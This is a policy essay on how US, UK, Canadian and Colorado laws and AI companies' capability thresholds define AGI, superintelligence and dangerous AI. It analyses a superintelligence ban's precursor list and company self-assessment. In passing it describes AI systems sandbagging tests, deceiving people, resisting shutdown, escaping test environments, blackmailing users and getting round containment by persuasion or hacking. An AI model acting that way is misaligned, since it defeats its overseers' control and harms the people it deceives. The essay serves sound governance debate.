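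The choice between "most" and "a broad range" may matter more in practice than the choice between equaling people and exceeding them, because no test is precise enough to separate a system that exactly matches people from one that is slightly better. A system could easily equal people in a broad range of subjects but not in most of them, and S. 5493 would then ban a system that S. 2938 does not class as superintelligent.

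### Why breadth might deserve a line of its own

The best argument for a legal line at human-level breadth is that broad systems are hard to contain. A company can contain a narrow system by blocking the few things it does. A chess program, for example, can't talk an employee into revealing a password. A system with most human abilities can get around any one barrier in many ways. If it can't break into a server, it might persuade somebody to let it in, or earn money and rent another server. Its abilities also reinforce each other. For example, a hacker who understands how an office works knows whom to impersonate.

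This argument also gives a reason to compare AI with people. Banks, power stations and armies have built their defences against human adversaries, who need sleep, can be in only one place and usually fear prison. Software with the same abilities could run as thousands of copies, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter it. Existing defences would therefore stop being enough at roughly human level. Both sponsors of S. 5493 justify the ban as a matter of control. Sanders told Cappelletti that he didn't want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", and in a press release from Sanders's office, Casar called for a ban on "AI systems too powerful to control".

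A broad system might also cause a harm that nobody had thought to include in a list of dangers. A definition based on breadth still covers that system.

The argument gives less support to the wording of either bill. Getting past human defences probably takes a small set of abilities, such as hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and avoiding detection. A system could have all of these and be poor at drawing or video editing, while one that can translate, diagnose illnesses and write decent poetry could still be easy to switch off. Human-level breadth is a rough sign that a system would be hard to contain, much as training compute is a rough sign of capability.

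### Disempowerment and precursors

S. 5493 partly addresses this weakness by covering danger directly. Its definition of superintelligence also includes any system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". According to the sponsors' summary, this includes overthrowing the US government. A system could meet this part of the definition without being good at most human tasks.

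It is hard to prove that a system is able to disempower humanity, because nobody can safely run the test that would settle it. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* raises a similar objection to defining AGI as whatever might lead to human extinction. The post argues that the law has to act before the harm, so a ban should cover concrete precursors, as nuclear treaties do. It also warns that courts can tolerate some ambiguity in ordinary crimes because a mistake there doesn't end civilisation, and that companies would find ways to satisfy only the letter of a vague rule.

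S. 5493 bans precursors to superintelligence as well, although the sponsors' summary doesn't mention its list of them. Schlangen quotes the provisions in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and using it only inside the company counts as deploying it. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes deceiving humans, "uplift" in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a system's capacity to modify its own functions.

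Most of the bill's effect would come from this list. Any system capable of disempowering humanity would almost certainly have at least one of these traits, so the ban on precursors would usually apply long before anyone had to decide whether a system was superintelligent. The ban that Schlangen describes extends to possession, but the summary may make it seem less strict. It describes a new federal agency that would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities" such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, which suggests that a company could keep its system while it fixed the problem.

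Schlangen's main objection is that the list outlaws AI that companies already have. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the list covers a system that automates the research either way.

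The sponsors may want this result, since Sanders thinks it irresponsible to let companies make these products more advanced while their leaders admit to losing control. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, which is consistent with banning the most capable ones. Schlangen's stronger criticism is that the bill is vague. It mentions recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, but never defines it, and its criminal penalties apply to people who act recklessly as well as those who break the law on purpose. An engineer who suspected that a model might "greatly" accelerate research, and kept training it, could face prison depending on how a court interpreted "greatly". American courts apply the vagueness doctrine most strictly to criminal laws.

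A treaty can limit the amount of enriched uranium a country holds, and inspectors can weigh it. Deceiving humans is much harder to measure. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans in some sense, and so does a chatbot that plays a murderer in a mystery game. The case for banning precursors is good, but they aren't yet the crisp thresholds that the lawyer's post asks for.

Some people who share the sponsors' worries rejected the ban for other reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach". Casar said in November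 that a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. Such a bill could omit the comparison with humans.

### Uneven abilities

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, the best reported result. This test, which Mazeika and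 colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's.

Whether AI with this mixture of abilities is "human-level" depends on the wording.

- Under OpenAI's charter it probably isn't, because 41.3% of projects is not most of them, and the index doesn't include physical work at all.
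- Under S. 2938, the answer could turn on the words "domains or tasks". If a court counted academic subjects, AI might match people in most of them. If it counted freelance projects, AI would fall short.
- Under S. 5493, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that AI already matches people across a "broad range" of tasks.
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Current AI clearly falls short of that.

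The same unevenness undermines tests borrowed from psychology. An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a few tests because human abilities tend to be correlated. Somebody who can prove a deep theorem can almost certainly remember what she did yesterday. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics under *A Definition of AGI* and none for storing long-term memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. So a machine's high score on a few tests is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's would be.

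A legal line based on human comparison can therefore apply too early or too late. A definition that covers systems that "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks may already include products that millions of people use safely. But if a definition requires every trait, a system could work alone for weeks, rewrite parts of itself and break into well-defended networks, yet fall outside the definition because it was bad at most other things. A system might also underperform on tests on purpose, which would make it look less than superintelligent. The definition of "scheming behavior" in S. 2938 includes a system "hiding its true capabilities".

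One reply is that the unevenness may not last. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, so Anthropic's result is a rise of almost 39 percentage points in thirteen months. If progress continues at a similar rate, disputes over the word "most" may soon end because AI will pass any reasonable version of the test. But a regulator would have very little time between the first system that arguably qualified and the first that obviously did. A legislature that wanted precautions in place by the time a system obviously qualified couldn't use the definition to trigger them.

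S. 2938 and the proposed treaty both use superintelligence to describe what they are meant to prevent or prepare for, but they take effect earlier, based on the scale of training. A vague comparison to humans does little harm here, because no company has to decide whether its own product counts as superintelligence.

### The six test systems

The table assumes the general model and the agent are about as capable as the best systems of late 2026. "Duties" refers to the testing rules in S. 2938, which don't depend on superintelligence.

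| Test system | AGI in OpenAI's charter | S. 2938, superintelligence | S. 2938, duties | S. 5493, human-level breadth | S. 5493, precursors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General model above 10^26 FLOP | Not yet | Doubtful | Yes | Arguable | Probably |
| 2. Tool-using agent | Not yet | Doubtful | No | Arguable | Probably |
| 3. Biological design model | No | No | Only above 10^26 | No | Yes, if it could help design a weapon |
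| 4. Search program | No | No | Only above 10^26 | No | No |
| 5. Content-ranking system | No | No | Only above 10^26 | No | Probably not |
| 6. Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No | No |

The general model can't work autonomously until somebody builds a scaffold for it, so it doesn't fit the charter's "highly autonomous systems". Both bills avoid this gap for superintelligence by counting abilities that someone could easily add. The agent already has the autonomy that S. 2938 requires, but people could dispute whether it has the required breadth. Its developer has no duties under that bill because the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under S. 5493, an agent that could hack into computers or automate AI research would be illegal regardless of its training compute.

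No definition based on human-level breadth covers the biological design model, which can't hold a conversation. The precursor list might cover it, because a model that proposes proteins with a desired property could also propose a toxin. That would be awkward for Casar, who said he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, because the same model may help design both drugs and weapons.

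AlphaZero and good classical chess programs play chess better than any person, but neither does anything broad enough to meet these definitions. The content-ranking system influences millions of people with one narrow ability, so it falls outside them too, unless a court decides that a misleading recommendation deceives humans. The definitions also exclude a calculator, which is better than everyone at arithmetic, because arithmetic is only one task.

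## The case for defining systems by dangerous capabilities

Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence partly by human-level breadth and partly by danger. A legislature could drop the comparison with humans and define the systems it covers only by the harm they could do. It would then need a *capability threshold*, a legal line drawn at something a system can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. The threshold would apply whether or not the system thinks like a person, and regardless of how much computation its training took.

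The main advantage of defining systems by dangerous capabilities is that the definition closely fits its purpose. A cyberattack that cuts a hospital's power is just as harmful if the software behind it is narrow and unlike a human. Schuett wanted legislators to define a law's scope by the risks the law is meant to reduce, and a capability threshold does this more directly than any definition discussed so far.

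A definition based on dangerous capabilities also holds up better as the technology changes. More efficient algorithms can bring a dangerous model under a compute threshold, but it would still meet a capability threshold. Such a definition can account for the tools and scaffold around a model, which training compute doesn't measure. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, for example, covers a "tool-augmented model". Developers can then match the remedy to the danger, by filtering questions about pathogens in one case and cutting a model off from the internet in another.

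### The UK's superintelligence bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

The full draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or surroundings "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". This covers trained models, because their developers don't write out their responses, and excludes calculators. A classical chess program is harder to classify, because its programmers wrote every instruction but couldn't foresee every move, and "specified" could refer to the instructions or the moves.

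PauseAI UK (2026), another campaign group, suggested narrower wording for a different bill, on cybersecurity, to leave out AI that poses no additional threat. Its wording, "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning", clearly excludes the chess program, but it names a technique. PauseAI UK was writing about the reporting of failures in critical infrastructure, where naming a technique makes sense because engineers can trace a bug in ordinary code much more easily than a pattern that a model has learned. It makes less sense in a bill about what a system could do to the country.

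Under ControlAI's draft, an AI system is superintelligent if it could seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities. It doesn't have to be good at many human tasks. The government had told the House of Lords in January 2026 that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The draft avoids that disagreement by using "superintelligence" only as a label for a kind of danger.

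Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, which reported the bill's introduction, quotes the definition with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". The rest of the quotation matches the draft, and the difference doesn't affect the meaning.

Sobel and ControlAI had earlier tried a different definition in a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system had to be able to do all three, and it's hard to say what would prove that it could upend international stability. The newer definition drops that requirement. It also drops "autonomously", so a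 hacking system that a hostile state directed at every step could count as superintelligent if it was powerful enough.

The government won't support the bill. It says a ban isn't the "right approach" but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, according to Out-Law. The wording is still worth studying because the bill is one of the few attempts to write a whole statute around dangerous capabilities.

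### The four authorities

The draft lists four "relevant human authorities": the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. The list reflects the concerns of the draft's sponsor, Sobel, who wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security priority.

A system that could shut down the country's card payments for a month could do enormous damage, but the definition requires the damage to result from the system's power over one of the four authorities. The list leaves out banks, power companies, hospitals, Parliament and the courts. A prosecutor could answer that the system would have to "circumvent" the intelligence services, which help defend the country against cyberattacks. That argument might work, but it would make the list almost pointless, because nearly any successful crime circumvents the police. The only real limit would then be the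 requirement of "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom".

Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence could seize control of critical infrastructure, so he presumably means to cover such attacks. Adding the operators of that infrastructure to the list would make this clear.

Slow harm is harder to cover by redrafting the definition. "Displace" has no time limit, so the definition could cover a system that ministries came to rely on until officials could no longer overrule it. But officials would have lawfully chosen each step, and a court would struggle to say when the system became capable of displacing anyone. A system that gradually made lending less fair, or elections less trusted, would probably fall outside the definition altogether. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of company policies in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for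 Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that categories based on capabilities leave out large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms.

### Four skills and the word "independently"

This definition would be as hard to test safely as the Sanders–Casar bill's clause on disempowering humanity, so the draft, like that bill, also restricts precursors. These include four "precursor skills" that a minister would have to specify in regulations.

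| Skill | What the system can do independently | A difficulty with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gain unauthorised access to computer systems or networks | No minimum difficulty, so guessing weak passwords might count |
| Manipulation | Get people to do things that foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public | Someone must show that the kind of action doesn't materially limit the system's persuasiveness |
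| Acquiring money | Obtain or control enough funds, credit or income to buy resources | A profitable share-trading program might count |
| High-risk technology | Design, produce, modify or procure things such as biological weapons or armed drones | Design alone is enough |

A system can act "independently" even when people are involved, if their involvement is nominal, if they only supply resources or carry out the system's instructions, or if they otherwise don't exercise "meaningful human direction or control" over the important steps. For example, a system still acts independently if a technician mixes chemicals exactly as it directs, but not if a chemist plans the work herself and uses the system to check her arithmetic.

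The test is hardest to apply when an untrained person asks a system for a weapon and follows its instructions. Although the person chose the goal, the system would probably count as independent because it chose the steps, and the test depends on who controlled them. This result is sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid the law by employing somebody to click "approve".

The draft leaves that loophole open for AI research. It bans automated AI research and development where the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI sets or materially influences the aims or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. The test doesn't require the approval to be meaningful, so a company could perhaps comply by having an engineer quickly approve dozens of research plans without examining them.

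The penalties make vague wording more serious. A person who does something "designed to produce a material improvement" in one of the skills can face life imprisonment, and intending to produce benefits is no defence. An improvement is material if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase in the skill. Read literally, this could criminalise a security firm that trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find security holes, because the model would also have the skill to gain unauthorised access.

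### Thresholds inside the companies

AI companies were using capability thresholds before any legislature tried to. Sixteen of them promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, according to Raman and colleagues.

Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July. OpenAI's are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the framework's categories and levels.

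| Company | A threshold for weapons or cyberattacks | A threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
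| OpenAI | Critical: without human intervention, finds and develops working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems | High: an effect "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |

A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

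Anthropic's test for doubled progress is stricter than it may sound because yearly gains multiply. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, training becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which makes training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, not 18 (twice 9).

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" for the most serious threats. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying some protections before a model reaches such a level. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" for certain domains.

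The companies don't agree with one another, or with ControlAI, about which capabilities belong on the list. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks. OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion, although manipulation is one of the four skills in the UK draft. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company deals with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons for this unconvincing and pointed out that the framework's first version had set a Critical threshold at content persuasive enough to move "almost anyone" to act against their interests.

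### Where people remain the yardstick

Most of these thresholds compare the machine with people, but for a different reason than South Korea's or Vietnam's definitions do. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers a model that meaningfully helps a "novice" (anyone with basic relevant training) create a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison matters because novices far outnumber experts, so a model that enables novices to create such a threat greatly increases the number of people who could carry out an attack.

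Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons uses the same reasoning at the other end of the scale. It applies when a well-funded team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist, even if the model resembles the specialist in no other way. There might be only hundreds of such specialists, and their scarcity is a form of protection that disappears once a model can replace them.

For AI research, OpenAI's comparison to a mid-career assistant and Anthropic's to an "entire set" of researchers both describe how much faster the work would go. In March 2025, Anthropic also listed a separate, much lower threshold, the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work". Its current policy has no such threshold, although it says that earlier or easier-to-measure ones may be sensible.

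These comparisons avoid two problems with AGI. A system has to match people at only one job, so uneven abilities matter less. The companies also use baselines from a fixed date. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and its help with research against OpenAI staff's productivity in 2024. Without a fixed date, a model might seem to add little because people already had last year's model.

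They are still imprecise. Mid-career engineers vary a great deal, and "highly performant" doesn't narrow the range much, so somebody has to judge whether a model has reached this level. For GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, that was OpenAI, which wanted to sell both. In November 2026 it decided that Astra had reached the level and Sol had not, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

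### Companies marking their own work

The most obvious weakness of the existing thresholds is that companies apply them to themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees those leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated member of staff normally make the final decision. Both companies can also rewrite their thresholds.

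Both critics and defenders can cite OpenAI's handling of Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the company for not working out what those safeguards would be. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes pausing internal activities that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and adding new monitoring of the model's actions.

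Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework itself. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the breach. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, and the company released the model two days later.

The threshold affected OpenAI's behavior. The company quickly disclosed an inconvenient result, restricted its own work and accepted monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs. The August announcement also restated the April 2025 cyber threshold almost word for word, so OpenAI hadn't loosened it to accommodate Astra. But OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were good enough, less than a month after the problem arose. An outside regulator might have made the same decision, but the public would have had more reason to trust it.

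Outsiders can check some of these ratings. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the model broke into the network within five hours, although the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

That is good evidence that someone other than the developer can test for a dangerous capability. It's weaker evidence that outside testing would catch a dishonest company, since OpenAI itself had already rated this model Critical. A company that rates a dangerous model as safe and declines to share it is more worrying. PauseAI UK says voluntary sharing has already proved insufficient, and cites Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving access beforehand.

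A statute could require companies to give inspectors access to their AI systems. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors operate a company's system and forbid the company to watch the tests or keep details of them. This secrecy would make it harder to train a model to pass. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which frontier developers must make a case for safety, and whether the case is adequate. So the objection is a strong argument against letting companies set the thresholds, but not against writing them into law.

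### Dangers nobody put on the list

A list of dangerous capabilities can include only those that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's framework narrows the list further by setting thresholds only for capabilities whose harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow harm that society could still repair fails the last condition, however large it is. A danger that nobody knows how to measure is also excluded, though it may be just as serious.

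A list of dangerous capabilities can be expanded as new dangers are recognised. Under ControlAI's draft, a minister could add a precursor skill with Parliament's approval, without a new statute. OpenAI keeps "research categories" for possible dangers it doesn't yet understand well enough to set a threshold, including a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown. These arrangements shorten the delay between recognising a danger and regulating it, but they can't prevent the first harm from a danger that nobody recognised beforehand.

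The draft's definition of superintelligence partly fills this gap, since it covers any method of defeating the four authorities, including methods nobody has imagined, which a list of skills would miss. But it is much harder to test than the four skills because it is based on the final outcome, which gives a developer very little to measure. ControlAI therefore has good reason to use both, even if its list of authorities is too short and some of its skills are too broad.

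### The six test systems

The general model and the agent in the table are again assumed to be about as capable as the best systems of late 2026. The last column shows whether a system could reach one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds if its developer had adopted them.

| Test system | AI system, UK draft | Precursor skill, UK draft | Superintelligence, UK draft | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
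| 1. General model above 10^26 FLOP | Yes, once it is running | Probably, once it has tools | Doubtful | Yes |
| 2. Tool-using agent | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| 3. Biological design model | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes, if it enables a new weapon |
| 4. Search program | AlphaZero yes, classical chess program arguable | No | No | No |
| 5. Content-ranking system | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| 6. Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No |

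A general model can't break into anything until somebody connects it to a computer. The American bills count abilities that someone could easily add to a model. The UK draft has no such clause, so a developer might argue that the bare model can't break into systems and isn't covered. OpenAI avoids this argument by judging what a model can do with the right tools.

Capability thresholds work best on the agent. Its model was trained with too little compute to meet the thresholds in California and New York, but the agent clearly has the cyberattack skill. Whether it counts as superintelligent depends on how broadly a court reads "circumvent".

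A biological design model could help a trained scientist more than a novice, so it fits OpenAI's Critical threshold better than its High one. The Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI already assesses specialised science models this way. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes tests of predicting protein function and of screening how coronaviruses enter cells. The difficulty under the UK draft is independence, because the scientist chooses the target and decides what to make. But the model does the designing, which can be enough on its own.

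Neither AlphaZero nor a classical chess program has a dangerous capability. A program that used the same search method to trade shares profitably might count as having one, the ability to acquire money, if it was an AI system.

The content-ranking system influences more people than any of the others, but mostly by getting them to watch another episode. The UK draft's definition of manipulation skill excludes systems whose persuasive power depends heavily on the kind of action involved, so it probably excludes this one. OpenAI's thresholds don't cover persuasion. The calculator's responses are fully specified in advance, so the draft excludes it at the first step, and it has no capability that any of the thresholds cover.

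## The case for regulating uses and developers instead of defining AI

A capability threshold still requires someone to examine a machine and decide whether it meets the threshold. A legislature can avoid much of that work by regulating what people do with any kind of software, or by regulating the companies that spend the most on developing it. Neither approach needs a general definition of AI, though both need other definitions.

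### Verbs, not nouns

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI. The technologies vary so much and change so fast that even a thoughtful definition soon covers too much, too little or nothing relevant. They think California's law on social media bots defined "bot" so broadly that owning a smartphone might make a person a bot. Federal vehicle safety standards are too narrow, because they are written as if only humans drive and so could exclude automated cars that drive better than people do.

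Casey and Lemley's main advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns". For driving, as Schuett quotes them, "what we actually need are rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior", and such rules don't require anyone to decide whether a car is a robot. Where a law can't avoid that question, they want courts to decide it case by case. If there must be a written definition, they want regulators to write it and replace it often.

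Regulating conduct without defining AI works best where the law already has a standard for bad conduct. A court can decide after a crash whether the driving was unsafe, but a developer who must test a product before launch needs to know beforehand whether that duty applies, and case-by-case judgment gives her little help. Rules about some activities also have to specify the technology involved. A rule about training, for example, has to say what kind of model it means, or it would cover a student training any model on a laptop.

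Schuett proposes that legislators start from a risk and then describe its causes. A cause can be how a system is made, such as by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and may find loopholes in them. It can also be what people use the system for, such as face recognition, or what the system can do, such as move physical objects. He graded all three kinds of definition against his six requirements, and each did better than definitions of AI. Only definitions based on use passed on over-inclusiveness. None passed on under-inclusiveness, because a risk rarely has just one cause.

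He therefore suggests combining them, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", meaning learning from labelled examples. This is more precise, but each added condition makes the rule easier to avoid. A police force could avoid this one by buying a system trained without labels, even if it misidentified just as many people. Legislators could prevent this by leaving out the technique and regulating only the use.

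### Canada's automated decision systems

Canada's federal government does roughly this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers "automated decision systems", which it defines as technology that helps with or takes over "the judgment of human decision-makers". The definition mentions both rules-based systems and neural networks. The directive also defines AI as technology for tasks that "would ordinarily require biological brainpower", but doesn't use the term in the clause that sets its scope.

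The best argument for regulating uses is that a person refused a benefit loses the same money whichever technique produced the refusal. Suppose a department uses handwritten rules to recommend which benefit claims to refuse, and later replaces them with a neural network. That change could turn ordinary software into an AI system under the EU's definition. In Canada, the department has the same kinds of duties before and after. It must publish an impact assessment, tell applicants that software is involved, explain decisions and offer recourse. At the higher impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

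The word "judgment" is difficult to apply. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive doesn't cover a program that calculates costs from published prices, or one that limits a benefit to people aged 18 or over if the regulations plainly set that limit. It does cover a program that summarises a client's file for the officer deciding eligibility, because the program assists the officer's judgment. The distinction is sensible, since a program can't take away discretion that the law never gave. But a programmer can miscode a clear rule, and the directive wouldn't apply even if the mistake stopped thousands of people's benefits.

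### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed an act in 2024 to regulate "high-risk" AI systems, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as a new framework for "automated decision making technology". The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual, and it doesn't mention AI.

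That is so broad that legislators had to exclude calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls by name. They also excluded spreadsheets that need human analysis, but only if these don't use machine learning, so the law still has to distinguish between techniques.

The law also applies only to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company using such a tool must tell people beforehand and explain the tool's role within thirty days of a decision that goes against them. It must also offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of these requirements, except when they act as employers.

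California's rules on the same subject also begin on 1 January 2027. They cover only software that makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer can avoid them by having the output reviewed by someone who understands it and has the authority to change the result. Such a review would not exempt the employer in Colorado, because the law there also covers software that "assists" a decision. But Colorado excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise information for review, whereas Canada includes summaries that help an officer decide. Canada's choice seems better, because a summary that leaves out one medical letter can determine the outcome of a claim.

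Colorado's attorney general published interim draft rules in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would get the final rules only shortly before the law took effect. He also wanted a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision. The law's definition leaves out AI, but people still argue about its scope, now over what counts as influence. Influence is probably a better thing to argue about, because it has more to do with whether an applicant was harmed.

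### Before anyone has chosen a use

Canada's directive excludes systems in test environments. Colorado's definition of a developer leaves out anyone who builds a tool for internal purposes and doesn't offer it to others for consequential decisions. These exclusions make sense for benefits and hiring, because a tool can't lead to anyone being refused until it is used on real applicants.

Regulating uses makes less sense for a general model that could do harm before release. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites recent incidents in which models that companies were using internally escaped their test environments. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a tendency to deceive would probably arise during training, and that users could seldom detect it and might even be its victims, for instance if a model blackmailed them. They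 add that legislators can't list the uses of AI in advance because new ones are still appearing.

A legislature could count internal operation as a use, as Sanders and Casar's bill does when it treats running a system inside the company as deploying it. But almost every software company runs programs internally, so the legislature would have to specify which programs the rule covers. That would still require a definition based on compute, capability or something else.

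Ball and Ramakrishnan also think use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because they apply to many more people. They cite a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which covered anything with a material effect on access to a job. Because an algorithm chooses who sees a job advert on social media, a business that posted one might have had to write an impact assessment. This is a good criticism of that bill, but Colorado's law excludes both advertising and tools that an individual uses solely to draft text. Careful exceptions can remove much of the burden, although Colorado's take up several pages.

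### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose *entity-based regulation*, which applies to a company because of its own characteristics, such as its spending. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from regular disclosures to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which duties would be best.

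Some advocates of regulating AI developers think these companies are more like banks than drug makers, because a widely used AI system needs constant monitoring and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it. The law can approve a pill as a product because nothing its maker does after it leaves the factory can normally make it more dangerous. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank.

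Supervising developers also covers risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. It might also own a capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that contains some. Using the two together could be dangerous, but a regulator that examined each model separately might approve both.

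The approach also avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine models, so a duty to report each "new model" invites arguments about trivial changes. A covered company could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities in anything it was training, storing or running. A spending test also gives companies no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, whereas they might have one if finding such an ability triggered the duties.

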